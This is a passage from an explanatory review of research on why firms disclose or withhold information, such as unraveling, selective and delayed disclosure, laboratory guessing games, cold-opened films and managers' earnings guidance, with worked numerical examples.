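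In this example there can be two ranges, "weak" and "strong". Investors take "weak" to mean a value between zero and $30 million, so they pay $15 million, and "strong" to mean between $30 million and $100 million, so they pay $65 million. A manager whose firm is worth $20 million would like a price of $30 million. Saying "weak" brings a price $15 million too low and saying "strong" brings one $35 million too high, so the manager tells the truth. The boundary falls at $30 million because a manager whose firm is worth exactly that wants $40 million, and the two prices are each $25 million away. Vague statements keep the manager honest because they rule out small exaggerations.

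As interests diverge, the ranges become fewer and less useful. If the manager wants to exaggerate by only $5 million, three ranges are possible, with boundaries at about $13 million and $47 million. If the manager wants to exaggerate by $20 million, only two are possible, and "weak" covers only firms below $10 million, so almost all managers say "strong". From $25 million upwards, investors learn nothing from any statement.

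Investors sometimes have more reason to believe a company when potential rivals are also listening. The company may want investors to think demand is high but rivals to think it is low. Exaggerating demand to impress investors could then encourage rivals to enter the market.

### Some proof and some talk

Most company announcements combine claims that an auditor can check with claims that nobody can verify. A retailer might report that sales fell by 10% and add that customers remain enthusiastic. If every retailer with falling sales would say the same about its customers, investors should ignore that claim when they price the shares.

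The endowment model relies on companies being unable to prove that they have no information. When investors ask about a drug trial, a company can reply that it has no results yet. A company with bad results would say the same if it thought it could get away with it, so investors learn no more from the reply than from silence. If companies could prove they had no results, for example by letting the laboratory confirm that the samples were still untested, those without results would do so. Investors would then know that the remaining companies had results, and unraveling would begin again. Falsely claiming to have no results also carries more legal risk than silence.

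In theory, a firm can also make an unverifiable claim credible by publicly wasting money. Bertomeu and colleagues construct a case in which a firm too weak to afford real verification spends its entire value on a report that proves nothing. If verification costs $10 million, a firm worth $6 million spends $6 million on the report, investors conclude that it is worth $6 million, and it is left with nothing. No other weak firm gains by copying it, because raising its price by a dollar costs a dollar. The price therefore reveals each firm's value. Bertomeu and colleagues doubt that managers would do this when staying silent leaves them better off. The example is more useful for showing that the standard results depend on what else a firm can do.

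### Showing only the best evidence

A firm with many pieces of evidence can disclose some and withhold the rest. *Not Only What But also When* (Guttman, Kremer and Skrzypacz, 2011) describes earlier work by Hyun Song Shin on firms with several projects, each of which may succeed or fail. In Shin's "sanitization" strategy, the firm reports the successes and leaves out the failures.

Suppose a drug company is running ten trials. Each has a 50% chance of success, and by the end of the year each has an 80% chance of having finished. The company announces five successes. Before the announcement, any one trial had a 40% chance of having succeeded, a 40% chance of having failed and a 20% chance of being unfinished. The other five must have failed or be unfinished, so each has a two-thirds chance of having failed and a one-third chance of still running. Each therefore has a one-in-six chance of eventual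 success. Investors who reason this way expect slightly fewer than six successes in total, while those who assume that the other five trials still have even odds expect seven and a half.

The company gains from its selective disclosure only if the missing trials are failures. If all five are still running, investors are too pessimistic about them, and the company can't prove investors wrong. Investors have reason to be skeptical about the other five only if they know that there were ten trials.

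Outsiders who trade on what they find have different incentives. Gao and Lu (2024) study an investor who may discover evidence about a company, and may then find further evidence that helps to interpret it. The investor takes a position in the shares, publishes some or all of the findings and then closes the position. The investor always discloses the initial evidence, even though the market doesn't know whether such evidence exists, because someone who can bet on a fall in the price has no reason to suppress bad news. But the investor may withhold the evidence needed to interpret it, so a damning report by an investor who has bet against the company may leave out important context.

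### Audiences that might react badly

All these models assume that the firm knows what its audience wants to hear. In CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Silence is Safest*, Philip Bond and Yao Zeng drop that assumption. Their main example is a firm selling securities to investors who may like or dislike volatile cash flows. Revealing very high or very low volatility is a gamble, because one type of investor will pay a lot and the other very little. If firms at both extremes stay silent, investors average over the two, and the price is much the same whichever type is buying. Firms in the middle disclose, since neither type will react strongly.

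Uncertainty about its audience can keep a firm silent only if the firm also dislikes risk. Otherwise, it would compare only average prices and the usual unraveling would follow. Bond and Zeng cite a finding that top business schools are the least likely to disclose their rankings and middling ones the most likely. This fits their pattern, but a famous school may simply assume that applicants already know its ranking.

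A firm may also stay silent because the listener would use the information to demand better terms. For example, a monopolist charges a buyer exactly what she has proved she would pay. Ali and colleagues show that partial proof can still help the weaker party in such negotiations.

Suppose a supplier's only customer is a carmaker. A part is worth $100 to the carmaker, and its cost to the supplier could be anything from zero to $100. With no information about that cost, the carmaker does best by offering $50, and suppliers with higher costs refuse. If those suppliers can prove that their cost is above $50 without revealing the exact figure, the carmaker's best offer to them is $75, and those with costs between $50 and $75 now make a sale. Suppliers with costs below $50 say nothing and still get $50. The carmaker can infer from a supplier's silence that it is efficient, which is good news that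 the carmaker would like to exploit. The supplier's shareholders may never hear this news if the supplier can't tell them without also telling the carmaker.

### Disclosures that investors misread

Investors also misunderstand what companies tell them, and this can increase disclosure. *Disclosure under Noisy Information Processing* (Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu, 2026) assumes that investors read each report with some error. Investors know that only firms above the threshold disclose, so when they read a report from the weakest of these firms, they allow for the chance that the firm may be better than it looks. On average, they price the firm above its true value.

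With a cost of $10 million and no blur, the threshold was $20 million. As a rough calculation, if the blur adds $5 million to the price of the weakest firm that discloses, the condition becomes T + 5 − 10 = T/2, and the threshold falls to $10 million. If the blur adds $10 million, every firm discloses.

In the full model, small disclosure costs lead to complete disclosure, and larger ones generally allow two equilibria. In the equilibrium with more disclosure, a higher cost increases disclosure further, because firms will bear that cost only if silence is correspondingly worse for them. Silence is worst when almost every firm discloses, since a silent firm is then assumed to have very bad news. The higher cost itself gives no firm a reason to disclose. The paper offers this result as a reason why studies find no consistent link between competitive costs and disclosure, and suggests that it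 could explain why companies pay for expensive, unreliable environmental ratings.

A theory that allows disclosure to rise or fall with its cost is hard to refute, so Bertomeu and colleagues propose testing several relationships together. In either equilibrium, higher costs and more noise should have opposite effects on disclosure.

### Waiting for a better moment

A firm can also delay disclosure. Viral Acharya, Peter DeMarzo and Ilan Kremer (2011) studied a firm that knows a public announcement is coming, such as figures for its whole industry. Smith describes waiting as having an option value for the firm. Suppose the firm is worth $35 million and investors will pay $33 million for it if it stays silent. Disclosing now would raise its price by $2 million. But if the industry figures are good, investors might pay $40 million for the silent firm, which is $5 million more than it is worth.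 If the figures are bad, it can still prove that it is worth $35 million. Bad industry news may therefore lead several firms to disclose at once what they have known for weeks.

Guttman and colleagues (2014; draft 2011) model a firm that can receive up to two pieces of news over two periods. If two firms have each disclosed the same single piece by the end, investors pay more for the one that disclosed it late, even though the one that disclosed early might seem less likely to be hiding something.

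Investors pay more for a firm that publishes its first piece of news late because of what they infer about the second. Suppose they expect an unseen second piece to score 40 out of 100, allowing for the chance that it doesn't exist. If the first piece came out late, they can rule out the possibility that the firm held only a second piece scoring 35 in the first period. The firm would have published that piece then, because silence was worth even less. Ruling out these cases raises the expected score above 40. Waiting may mean a lower price in the first period, but a manager who expects to learn more has a reason to wait even when the news in hand is good enough to publish.

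## Do people treat silence as bad news?

Unraveling needs an audience that assumes the worst when a firm stays silent. It is hard to measure whether stock market investors do this, because usually only the managers know what a silent firm is hiding, whereas in a laboratory the experimenter knows too.

### A guessing game with five numbers

Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, turned the theory into a two-player game. A computer draws a secret number from 1 to 5 and shows it to the sender, who must either report it truthfully or send nothing. The receiver then guesses the number. Receivers earn more the closer their guess is to the secret number, while senders earn more the higher the guess, whatever the number is. If the number is 1 and the receiver guesses 1, the receiver gains 110 points and the sender loses 29. Two hundred points are worth a dollar. Participants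 play 45 rounds, each with a randomly chosen partner.

Reporting is free in this game, and the receiver knows that the sender has the number, so the only reason to stay silent is to hide it. In theory, senders should report everything above 1, and receivers who hear nothing should guess 1.

The main sessions had 324 participants. Some kept one role throughout and others switched roles at random, and some received feedback. The table covers the sessions with role switching and no feedback, which Jin and colleagues ran at Harvard Business School and repeated with 212 participants at New York University (NYU).

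| | Harvard | NYU |
|---|---|---|
| Senders who reported a 1 | 11% | 6% |
| Senders who reported a 2 | 43% | 40% |
| Senders who reported a 3 | 78% | 86% |
| Senders who reported a 4 | 93% | 98% |
| Senders who reported a 5 | 93% | 97% |
| Average number that silent senders held | 1.80 | 1.63 |
| Average guess after silence | 2.28 | 2.08 |

Receivers treated silence as bad news, but they did not lower their guesses enough. Someone who inferred nothing from silence would guess 3, the average of the five numbers. Given how senders behaved, the Harvard receivers should have come down to 1.80, but they came down only to 2.28, which was about 60% of the adjustment needed. The NYU receivers made about two-thirds of the adjustment needed.

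That error was large enough to make hiding worthwhile for senders with the lowest number. When a Harvard sender had a 1, receivers guessed 1.53 on average if the sender reported it and 2.28 if the sender stayed silent. For a 2, the averages were 2.24 and 2.28, so the choice hardly mattered, and senders split fairly evenly between reporting and silence. Senders with a 3 or more did better by reporting. Unraveling was therefore mostly complete but stopped about one step early.

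Senders seem to have understood this, since their stated beliefs about what receivers would guess were accurate on average. Among senders with the same number, those who expected receivers to guess lower than that if they stayed silent were 24 percentage points more likely to report it. Receivers also acted on their stated beliefs, but many underestimated how much senders were hiding. Even participants who switched roles, and who hid many 1s and 2s as senders, still guessed too high as receivers when a sender was silent.

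Feedback helped a great deal. Among participants who received feedback and switched roles, guesses after silence fell by about 0.02 a round, or roughly 0.8 over 40 rounds. Guesses did not clearly decline among those who received no feedback and kept one role.

Receivers might also have guessed high out of kindness, since a low guess costs the sender money. To check, Jin and colleagues had 26 of the NYU participants guess again with a computer in the sender's place, so nobody else's pay was at stake. Their guesses rose slightly instead of falling, though the change was not statistically significant in so small a group. Risk aversion doesn't explain much of the error either. By the paper's calculation, a fairly risk-averse player should guess only about 0.06 higher than a risk-neutral one, and the actual error was almost half a point.

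### Buyers who learn from the market

The results of an older experiment fit the theory better. In *Theories and Tests of Blind Bidding in Sealed-bid Auctions*, Forsythe, Isaac and Palfrey (1989) set up laboratory markets in which sellers knew the quality of an item and could reveal it or make buyers bid blind. A model in which buyers "assume the worst" predicted behavior well, though traders approached that outcome gradually, through unraveling. By the end, the items tended to go to the buyers who valued them most.

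*The Selective Disclosure of Evidence* (Farina, Fréchette and colleagues, 2026) nonetheless lists this experiment, and a 1991 one by King and Wallin, among those in which sellers concealed more than theory predicts. Both descriptions can be right if much of the concealment happened before buyers learned to be suspicious.

If people learn skepticism from experience, it should be strongest where the truth comes out quickly. An investor who assumes a silent company's sales are fine will see the figures within months. Someone who assumes an unpublished safety test went well may never find out the result, and so has no chance to learn from it.

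### Choosing which evidence to show

Farina and colleagues recruited 414 students at Columbia and NYU to study senders who have more evidence than they can show. In their game, an urn is equally likely to be red or yellow. The sender sees its color and draws balls from it marked A, B, C or D. In a red urn 45% of the balls are As, and in a yellow one 10% are. The sender shows the receiver some of the balls, and the receiver states the probability that the urn is red. The sender earns more when that probability is higher. Across six versions of the game, the sender can show up to one ball or up to three, and draws either that maximum, 10 or 50.

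Suppose the receiver sees a single A, and senders always show an A when they have one. If the sender drew only one ball, the chance that the urn is red is 45/(45 + 10), or 82%. If the sender drew 50, the chance is close to 50%, because even a yellow urn yields at least one A in 50 draws 99.5% of the time. Receivers' answers averaged 82% in the first case and 64% in the second, so they made only about half the necessary discount for the sender's choice of ball.

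In the experiment, selected evidence misled receivers more overall than silence did. When senders could show everything they had drawn, they left out about a third of it, and receivers who saw nothing answered 10 to 15 percentage points too high. When senders had 10 or 50 balls to choose from, they almost always showed as many as they were allowed, and receivers' answers were 5 to 12 points too high. The two errors were similar in size, but receivers saw selected evidence in nearly every round and silence much less often.

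Receivers made these errors in the last 15 of 30 rounds, after repeatedly being told the color of the urn and every ball the sender had drawn. Evidently, people can stay too trusting even with far more feedback than investors usually get. Receivers also knew how many balls there were, whereas investors may not know how many drug trials a company ran.

Some senders turned down the chance to mislead. In the version with three balls out of 50, about 17% of senders tended to show poor letters when the urn was yellow, although they almost certainly had better ones. They averaged 51 points a round, compared with 65 for the majority who showed their best balls. The senders who showed poor letters made messages more informative than theory predicts. The correlation between the urn's color and the best possible answer was 0.39, against a predicted 0.22, but the correlation between the color and receivers'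 actual answers was only 0.15.

These senders also weaken the case for compulsory disclosure in this game, because they sometimes convey the truth by withholding a misleading A. In a simulation of the one-ball version, forcing senders to show their ball raised the correlation from 0.32 to 0.34 at best.

Senders can also overestimate how suspicious their audience will be. In the experiment in *Disclosure and Conditional Reasoning*, senders revealed more unfavorable information when they could disclose two attributes instead of one. They expected receivers to be especially suspicious of a sender who disclosed one attribute and left out the other, but receivers were no more suspicious than in the one-attribute case. A company that wrongly expects to be punished for silence may therefore publish bad news, at least until it notices that other companies hide theirs without being punished.

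### Films that critics did not see

Hollywood studios may have gone through this kind of learning. They normally show a film to critics before it opens, but sometimes they withhold it, which the industry calls a cold opening. Brown, Camerer and Lovallo (2012), in *To Review or Not to Review?*, found that among 1,303 widely released films, those with cold openings earned 10–30% more at the US box office, after controlling for quality and other factors.

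Moviegoers had good reason to be wary of films without advance reviews. Brown, Camerer and Lovallo (2013) report in *Estimating Structural Models of Equilibrium and Cognitive Hierarchy Thinking in the Field* that studios withheld about one film in ten from critics before release between 2000 and 2009. Critics later gave these films an average of 30 points out of 100, and none reached 67. Audiences seem to have expected better, since fans rated the withheld films about half a point lower, on a ten-point scale, than films of comparable quality that critics had seen in advance. The extra revenue from withholding a film was also smaller in Mexico, where films usually opened after the American reviews had come out.

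The revenue figure is less certain. Studios choose which films to withhold, and they never withhold excellent ones. When Brown and colleagues compared withheld films with others that had looked equally likely to be withheld, the premium rose to between 35% and 55%, but they caution that this does not prove causation. The premium also comes mostly from 2006 to 2009. In the earlier years it was statistically insignificant, and the matched comparison gave a negative figure. An unusually good trailer could explain both the revenue and the disappointment. However, among withheld films, those with unusually large marketing budgets did worse, which would be unexpected if studios were spending heavily to promote bad films with great trailers.

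Brown and colleagues explain the pattern with a "cognitive hierarchy" model, in which people reason through only a limited number of steps. Suppose film quality is spread evenly from 0 to 100. A moviegoer who takes no steps assumes that an unreviewed film is average, at 50. A one-step moviegoer realizes that studios facing such an audience would withhold every film below 50, and so expects 25. A two-step moviegoer assumes the audience contains both of these types. If the two are equally common, their average expectation is 37.5, so studios withhold films below that and the two-step moviegoer expects about 19. Further steps lower the expectation, but it would take an endless number of them to reach zero.

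When Brown and colleagues fitted this model to the box-office data, they estimated that moviegoers were about as sophisticated as participants in laboratory games. Studios initially acted as if their audience were much more sophisticated than that, but the share of films they withheld from critics rose from about 6% in 2000–2005 to 18% in 2006–2009, perhaps because they saw that withheld films did fine. Brown and colleagues think many people may not know whether critics have seen a film. The model doesn't distinguish these moviegoers from those who notice the silence but misread it, and a studio with a bad film benefits equally from both.

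### Salad dressing and restaurant grades

Before the Nutrition Labeling and Education Act made nutrition labels compulsory on most foods in the United States, manufacturers could decide whether to use them. *The Impact of Mandatory Disclosure Laws on Product Choices* (Mathios, 2000) uses supermarket sales data to examine the law's effect on salad dressings. Before the law, every low-fat dressing had a label and most of the fattier ones did not. Unraveling had begun but was far from complete, since fat content still varied widely among the unlabeled dressings. After the law, the fattiest dressings lost significant sales.

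Mathios concluded that compulsory labels can change what people buy even where voluntary disclosure is cheap and credible. This doesn't show that shoppers had been naive, because rational shoppers can also respond to labels. Suppose three unlabeled dressings contain 10, 14 and 18 grams of fat per serving. A rational shopper who can't tell them apart expects 14 grams from each, and will buy less of the fattiest one when its label shows 18. A better test of naivety is whether the unlabeled dressings lost sales as a group once labeled, because rational shoppers would already have expected the right average.

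Restaurant hygiene grades are another much-cited case. Farina and colleagues count a 2003 study by Ginger Jin and Phillip Leslie as field evidence of excessive concealment, but it is best known for finding that hospital admissions for food-borne illness fell by 20% after Los Angeles introduced grade cards in 1998. Daniel Ho and two co-authors reported in 2019 that better data did not support this result. A large salmonella outbreak had hit Southern California before the cards were introduced, and illness fell just as much in neighboring counties that had not changed their grading. This dispute over illness does not settle how diners interpret a missing card.

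### Would professional investors do better?

The NYU participants in the guessing game earned about $25 each, and a moviegoer risks the price of a ticket. Professional investors have far more at stake and more practice. Skeptical investors who sell shares also lower the price for everyone, while a skeptical moviegoer who stays at home doesn't help the people who buy tickets.

Still, professionals would have to cancel out the naive investors completely for silence to stop paying. Betting against an overpriced share is risky and can be expensive, so some of the naive opinion may remain in the price. A rough calculation shows how much that could matter. Take the earlier firms worth between zero and $100 million, but with free disclosure and no doubt that they are informed. Naive investors value any silent firm at $50 million. Skeptical ones value it at T/2, the true average below the disclosure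 threshold T. If naive opinion has a weight of w in the price, a firm at the threshold is indifferent when

T = 50w + (1 − w)T/2, which gives T = 100 × w / (1 + w)

Firms worth less than about $9 million stay silent if the weight is 10%, and the threshold rises to $20 million if it is 25%. The Harvard receivers behaved as if the weight were 40%, which would raise the threshold to about $29 million. That weight is probably too high for a large company that many analysts follow, and more plausible for a small one that few professionals study.

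In this example, naivety affects the disclosure threshold less than doubt about whether a firm is informed. A 10% weight on naive opinion produces the same $9 million threshold as a 1% chance that a firm knows nothing.

The objection to these studies is much weaker for a company's customers, because people choosing an electric heater are a lot like people choosing a film or a salad dressing, and no professional traders will correct their mistake.

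## Do managers withhold bad earnings news or warn early?

Outside the laboratory, most research on corporate silence uses earnings guidance. No rule requires it, so managers choose whether to issue a forecast. Anyone can see when a company hasn't issued one, and within months the actual results show roughly what its managers could have known. *Corporate Managers' Perspectives on Forward-Looking Guidance* (Call, Hribar and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 357 managers of US-listed companies in June 2021, mostly investor relations officers and chief financial officers. More than 80% said their company gave some kind of financial guidance, though often about sales instead of earnings.

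The forecast data are incomplete. Researchers usually take forecasts from commercial databases, and one of these, I/B/E/S, recorded guidance for only 58% of the companies in the survey. Some companies that researchers count as silent had therefore published a forecast.

Researchers have long disagreed about what managers do with bad earnings news. Some find that managers withhold it, hoping things will improve before they have to report it. Others find that managers warn investors early, mainly to avoid lawsuits and protect their reputations.

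### Bigger price moves on bad news

Kothari, Shu and Wysocki (2009), in *Do Managers Withhold Bad News?*, inferred from share prices that managers withhold bad news. If managers leak good news as it arrives but hold back bad news, investors will already know some of the good news by the time a company announces it. For example, if good news is worth $10 a share and $6 of that leaks early, the announcement raises the price by only $4. Unleaked bad news of the same size lowers the price by the full $10.

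Kothari and colleagues found this pattern in dividend-change announcements and management forecasts, and concluded that managers on average delay bad news. According to *The Effect of News*, a short review of the article, they ruled out four competing explanations. The gap also shrank after regulators stopped companies from briefing favored analysts privately.

The inference assumes that, apart from leaks, investors react equally to good and bad news of the same size. Some managers doubt this. In *The Economic Implications of Corporate Financial Reporting*, Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal (2005) surveyed 401 financial executives and interviewed 20. A few CFOs told them that a company's share price falls sharply if it misses the consensus, the average of analysts' forecasts, but that how far it beats the consensus matters little. Executives also believed that investors treat a miss as a sign of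 deeper hidden problems. If these executives are right, bad news would move prices more than good news even if managers announced both immediately.

Bao, Kim and colleagues, in *Do Managers Disclose or Withhold Bad News?*, used short interest as a more direct sign of what managers knew. Short interest is the amount of a company's stock that investors have borrowed and sold in the hope that the price will fall. Where it was higher than other factors could explain, companies disclosed less bad news in their guidance and 8-K filings. This suggests that managers kept quiet about problems that short sellers had noticed. But short sellers may also look for companies that hide things, in which case the pattern is weaker evidence about the typical manager.

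Press releases also become less informative when a company is doing badly. Costello College of Business' *'Nothing to see here'* (2025) reports that in good years they accounted for 27% of price discovery, the process by which new information reaches share prices, compared with 3% in bad years. Min Shen, one of the researchers, says managers try to delay bad news until a mandatory filing requires them to disclose it. Part of the gap may arise simply because a struggling company has fewer new contracts and products to announce.

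If managers do store up bad news, it should eventually come out all at once. Five setbacks that each cut a company's value by 5% would cause five separate falls if managers announced them one at a time, but a single fall of about 23% if they announced them together. In a model by Li Jin and Stewart Myers (2006), insiders absorb bad news until they can absorb no more, and then release everything. Jin and Myers found that crashes in individual shares were more common in countries where companies were less transparent. Amy Hutton, Alan Marcus and Hassan Tehranian (2009) found a similar link among US companies, using signs of manipulated earnings to measure how opaque a company was. The link weakened after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 tightened the rules on financial reporting.

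Swedroe's *More On The Bad News Delay* describes further research linking accumulated bad news to later crashes. None of this research measures the withheld news directly. A company that manipulates its earnings may already be in worse shape and so more likely to crash whatever it discloses.

### Warnings before the results

Skinner (1994), in *Why Firms Voluntarily Disclose Bad-News*, found that managers often announce bad results before they have to. He studied 93 randomly selected NASDAQ companies between 1981 and 1990. Voluntary earnings disclosures were rare, at about one for every ten quarterly earnings announcements. But they preceded about 25% of large negative earnings surprises, compared with less than 10% of other earnings announcements.

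Skinner's figures are also consistent with widespread hoarding of bad news, because managers gave no warning of about three in four large disappointments. He also found that share prices moved more on bad-news disclosures than on good-news ones, a pattern Kothari and colleagues later took as evidence of delay.

Skinner attributed the warnings to companies' concerns about lawsuits and reputation. US shareholders who buy at a price inflated by a misleading statement can sue for roughly the amount they overpaid, and most companies have said something optimistic that a lawyer can call misleading once bad news is out. Suppose a company's shares trade at $20 and it is hiding news that will cut the price to $15. If investors buy 2 million shares before the truth comes out, their claims could reach $10 million. If the company discloses the news after they have bought only 200,000, the claims fall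 to $1 million.

A warning can also split one large fall in the share price into two smaller ones. One CFO told Graham and colleagues that class-action lawyers use software to find companies whose shares have dropped more than 20% in a few days.

According to the reputation argument, admitting bad news now makes investors less suspicious later. Kellogg Insight's *Managing Managers' Reputations* describes a model by Anne Beyer and Ronald Dye with two types of manager. "Forthcoming" managers publish every forecast they receive, while "strategic" ones publish a forecast only when it suits them. Investors who see an unfavorable forecast think the manager is more likely to be forthcoming, so the next time that manager says nothing, they are more likely to believe there is nothing to report. A strategic manager may therefore publish some bad news to earn investors' trust, which makes it easier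 to hide something else later.

Managers' own accounts are mixed. Graham and colleagues asked executives which kind of news their company releases faster. Of those who answered, 53% said there was no difference, 27% said bad news and 21% said good news. Among the 82 who said bad news, 77% agreed that releasing it faster reduces the risk of lawsuits, and 77% agreed that it helps their reputation for transparency. Most executives didn't answer those last two questions, so the 77% figures don't describe managers in general.

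Among those who said good news came out faster, two-thirds agreed that bad news takes longer to analyze. Some CFOs admitted in interviews that they also wait in the hope of never having to disclose it. One example was a pension shortfall that might disappear if interest rates rose before the end of the year. Sales were shrinking by 0.9% on average at companies that released good news faster and growing by 9.4% at those that released bad news faster. Companies with the most bad news may therefore be the slowest to report it.

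Some apparent warnings are attempts to set an easy target. In the survey by Call and colleagues, about 60% of managers said their private earnings expectation was above the midpoint of the range they published, and less than 7% said it was below. Another 24% said it was probably above the top of the range. Managers want analysts to lower their forecasts to a level the company can beat, and 79% said it was very important to meet their own latest guidance. Researchers who treat every forecast below the consensus as an honest warning will therefore overstate how candid managers are.

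### Lawsuits and careers as causes

Ordinary data cannot easily show whether lawsuits prompt warnings, because the same bad news leads to both. Fear of lawsuits can also discourage forecasts. In Graham and colleagues' survey, 46% of executives agreed that saying less helps avoid lawsuits over predictions that turn out wrong. Call and colleagues found that only 9% of managers at companies that gave guidance were very concerned about shareholder lawsuits, compared with 47% at companies that did not. This may be because companies that fear lawsuits choose not to give guidance, or because managers stop worrying after giving it for years without being sued.

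Changes in the law offer a better test, but studies of them have reached conflicting results. *Litigation Risk and Voluntary Disclosure* (Joel Houston and three co-authors, 2019) uses three legal events that shifted the risk of shareholder lawsuits. Companies issued fewer forecasts when the risk fell and more when it rose, as Skinner's explanation predicts. *Shareholder Litigation and Corporate Disclosure* (Thomas Bourveau, Yun Lou and Rencheng Wang, 2018) finds the opposite, using state laws that made it harder to bring derivative suits, in which shareholders sue directors on the company's behalf. After these laws passed, companies issued more earnings forecasts and more voluntary 8-Ks.

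The type of lawsuit may explain the difference. An early warning reduces what shareholders can claim for having bought at an inflated price. It protects directors much less against a claim that they ran the company badly, and a missed forecast may even help the shareholders' case. If so, the threat of a lawsuit encourages disclosure only when disclosure reduces the damages.

Legal risk may also affect which day managers issue a warning. *The Strategic Timing of Management Earnings Forecasts* documents managers releasing bad-news forecasts at the same time as scheduled economic news. *The Strategic Timing of Management Earnings Forecasts Around Scheduled Releases* offers litigation as one explanation, because the overlap makes it harder for shareholders to show how much of a price fall was due to the company. Another explanation is that managers wrongly expect the economic news to distract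 investors.

Managers also hide bad news to keep their jobs. Ali, Li and Zhang (2018), in *Managers’ Career Concerns and Asymmetric Disclosure of Bad Versus Good News*, studied a legal doctrine that lets a company stop a former manager from joining a rival, on the grounds that the manager would inevitably reveal the company's secrets. Managers in states whose courts recognize the doctrine have fewer places to go if they lose their jobs. Recognition led managers to withhold more bad news relative to good news. According to *Restrictions on Managers’ Outside Employment Opportunities and Asymmetric Disclosure*, another account of this research, the effect was weaker at companies with more institutional shareholders and analysts. The doctrine also protects trade secrets, which could change what a company publishes, but this protection would not obviously affect bad news more than good.

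Severance pay should have the opposite effect, since it reduces what managers lose if they are fired. Terry College's *The softer side of severance pay* describes research by Stephen Baginski and co-authors that found a larger effect on disclosure by younger chief executives, who have more of their careers ahead of them. But *Does Ex Ante Severance Pay Affect the Timeliness of Bad News Disclosure?* finds that the link between severance and disclosure weakens when managers would lose much more than their salary by leaving. Severance is also weaker evidence about causes than a change in the law, because boards choose whether to offer it, and those that do may also insist on prompt reporting.

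### Estimating what managers never said

Researchers cannot observe the forecasts that managers withhold, but they can estimate how often managers withhold them. They assume a model of how managers decide whether to publish, then find the rate of withholding that best fits the published forecasts.

In *How often do managers withhold information?*, Bertomeu, Ma and Marinovic (2020) study annual earnings forecasts. They estimate that non-strategic reasons, such as not having the information, prevent managers from disclosing in 35% of cases. When managers are informed, they withhold 17% of the time. Out of 1,000 cases, 350 companies are therefore silent because they can't disclose and about 110 because they choose not to. Strategic silence makes up about 24% of the total silence.

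In some cases, managers may stay silent because they do not know what earnings will be. Hail, Wang and Zhang note that many companies stopped giving annual earnings estimates after the 2009 financial crisis because future cash flows had become too uncertain.

In the basic model, where a firm may know nothing, a 35% chance that a firm is uninformed and an even spread of values would lead 37% of informed firms to stay silent, about twice the estimate. One likely reason is that Bertomeu, Ma and Marinovic assume information persists from year to year. If a manager had a forecast last year, investors will assume the manager probably has one this year too, so silence looks more suspicious.

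Other estimates vary widely. In an earlier version, which used quarterly guidance, Ma, Bertomeu and Marinovic found that managers who were free to disclose withheld information between 4% and 21% of the time. In *The dynamics of concealment*, Bertomeu, Marinovic and colleagues (2022) modeled managers who build reputations over time and estimated that companies conceal information about 40% of the time. They also found that concealment raises investors' uncertainty by almost 8%, compared with 3% in the 2020 article. A company that goes years without issuing a forecast could be uninformed or secretive, and the estimate depends heavily on how researchers model that silence.

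*Random Disclosure Costs*, by Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu, has a theory in which each firm's disclosure cost is known only to that firm. They use 19,060 firm-years, each covering one company for one year, and measure news as the difference between earnings and the analysts' consensus, in standard deviations of actual earnings.

If the consensus is right on average, the good news that some companies disclose must balance the bad news that others withhold. The average published forecast was 0.21 standard deviations above the consensus, and the estimates imply that companies published one in about 35% of firm-years. In the other 65%, the news must therefore have averaged about 0.11 standard deviations below the consensus. A rational investor would mark down a silent company's expected earnings by this amount, known as the non-disclosure price.

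Companies report their earnings whether or not they gave a forecast, so researchers can compare each company's decision with its later results. On the paper's estimates, a company had a 38% chance of having issued a forecast if its earnings came in one standard deviation above the consensus, and a 30% chance if they came in equally far below. The gap shows that managers withheld bad news, but only to a modest extent.

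Actual results also include surprises that managers could not have foreseen. The errors in published forecasts suggest that managers could foresee about 42% of the variation in earnings relative to the consensus. After adjusting for this, a manager whose private news was one standard deviation better than the average for managers would publish a forecast about 40% of the time, compared with 28% for one whose news was one standard deviation worse.

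Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu can then estimate the disclosure costs that would lead managers to behave this way:

| Estimate | Standard deviations of earnings |
|---|---|
| Spread of managers' private news | 0.65 |
| Discount for silence | 0.11 |
| Average disclosure cost | 1.77 |
| Spread of disclosure costs | 4.04 |

The cost of disclosure varies about six times as much as the news, so whether a company publishes a forecast depends more on that cost than on how good its news is. If every company faced the average cost of 1.77, only about three in 1,000 would ever publish one. In the estimated model, about a third of companies have a cost below zero, which means that staying silent would hurt them, perhaps through a lawsuit or a damaged relationship with analysts. These companies publish even quite bad forecasts.

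In simple threshold models, managers never issue a forecast below a single cutoff, but actual forecasts range from very bad to very good. Dismissing the bad ones as random noise would not fix the models, because investors who know that some companies publish bad news will interpret other companies' silence differently.

The estimated "cost" is whatever would make managers' choices rational, so it need not be money. Habit could account for much of it. In Graham and colleagues' survey, 70% of executives agreed that limiting disclosure helps them avoid setting a precedent that may be hard to continue. If so, the estimated cost of silence would be high for a company that has always given guidance, and the estimated cost of guidance would be high for one that never has.

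Two of the paper's assumptions are doubtful. It treats published forecasts as managers' honest expectations, although Call and colleagues found that most managers deliberately set their forecasts low. It also assumes that disclosure costs are unrelated to the news. If managers risk lawsuits for staying silent mainly when the news is bad, the cost of disclosing falls as the news gets worse. Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu show that once costs and news can be related, the data are consistent with more than one answer.

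### Which bad news comes out early

A manager can both hoard bad news and warn investors early, because hoarding is measured from when the manager learns the news and early warning is measured back from the results. For example, if a manager learns in January that sales are weak, hopes for a recovery, and warns investors in late March, three weeks before the results, the manager has withheld the news for two months but still warned early. Kothari and colleagues were looking for the delay, and Skinner was looking for the warning, so their findings can both be right about the same company.

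Managers have the strongest reason to warn when an earnings shortfall is large and investors will soon see it. Waiting would gain them only a few weeks, and a sudden fall in the share price could lead to a lawsuit. They have more reason to wait when the problem is small or might reverse, such as a pension shortfall. In the simplest disclosure models, by contrast, the worst news stays hidden, because those models leave out the penalty managers face when the next earnings report reveals what they withheld.

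An early warning may still give investors little information. Skinner found that companies tended to give good news as a figure or range for the year's earnings, but bad news as a statement without figures about the current quarter. Investors might learn that the quarter would be disappointing, but not by how much or whether the trouble would continue into the next year.

Managers have more freedom with longer forecasts. Baginski, Campbell and colleagues (2019), in *Do Managers Bias Earnings Forecasts in Response to Current Earnings Surprises?*, studied forecasts that companies issued alongside their current results. The forecasts tended to be too optimistic when the results were bad and too pessimistic when they were good. A manager reporting a bad quarter can soften the news by forecasting a better year. Some of this may be honest error. Almost 90% of the managers in Call and colleagues'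 survey were at least 70% confident that earnings would fall within their initial guidance range, but their companies' past earnings had done so only 31% of the time.

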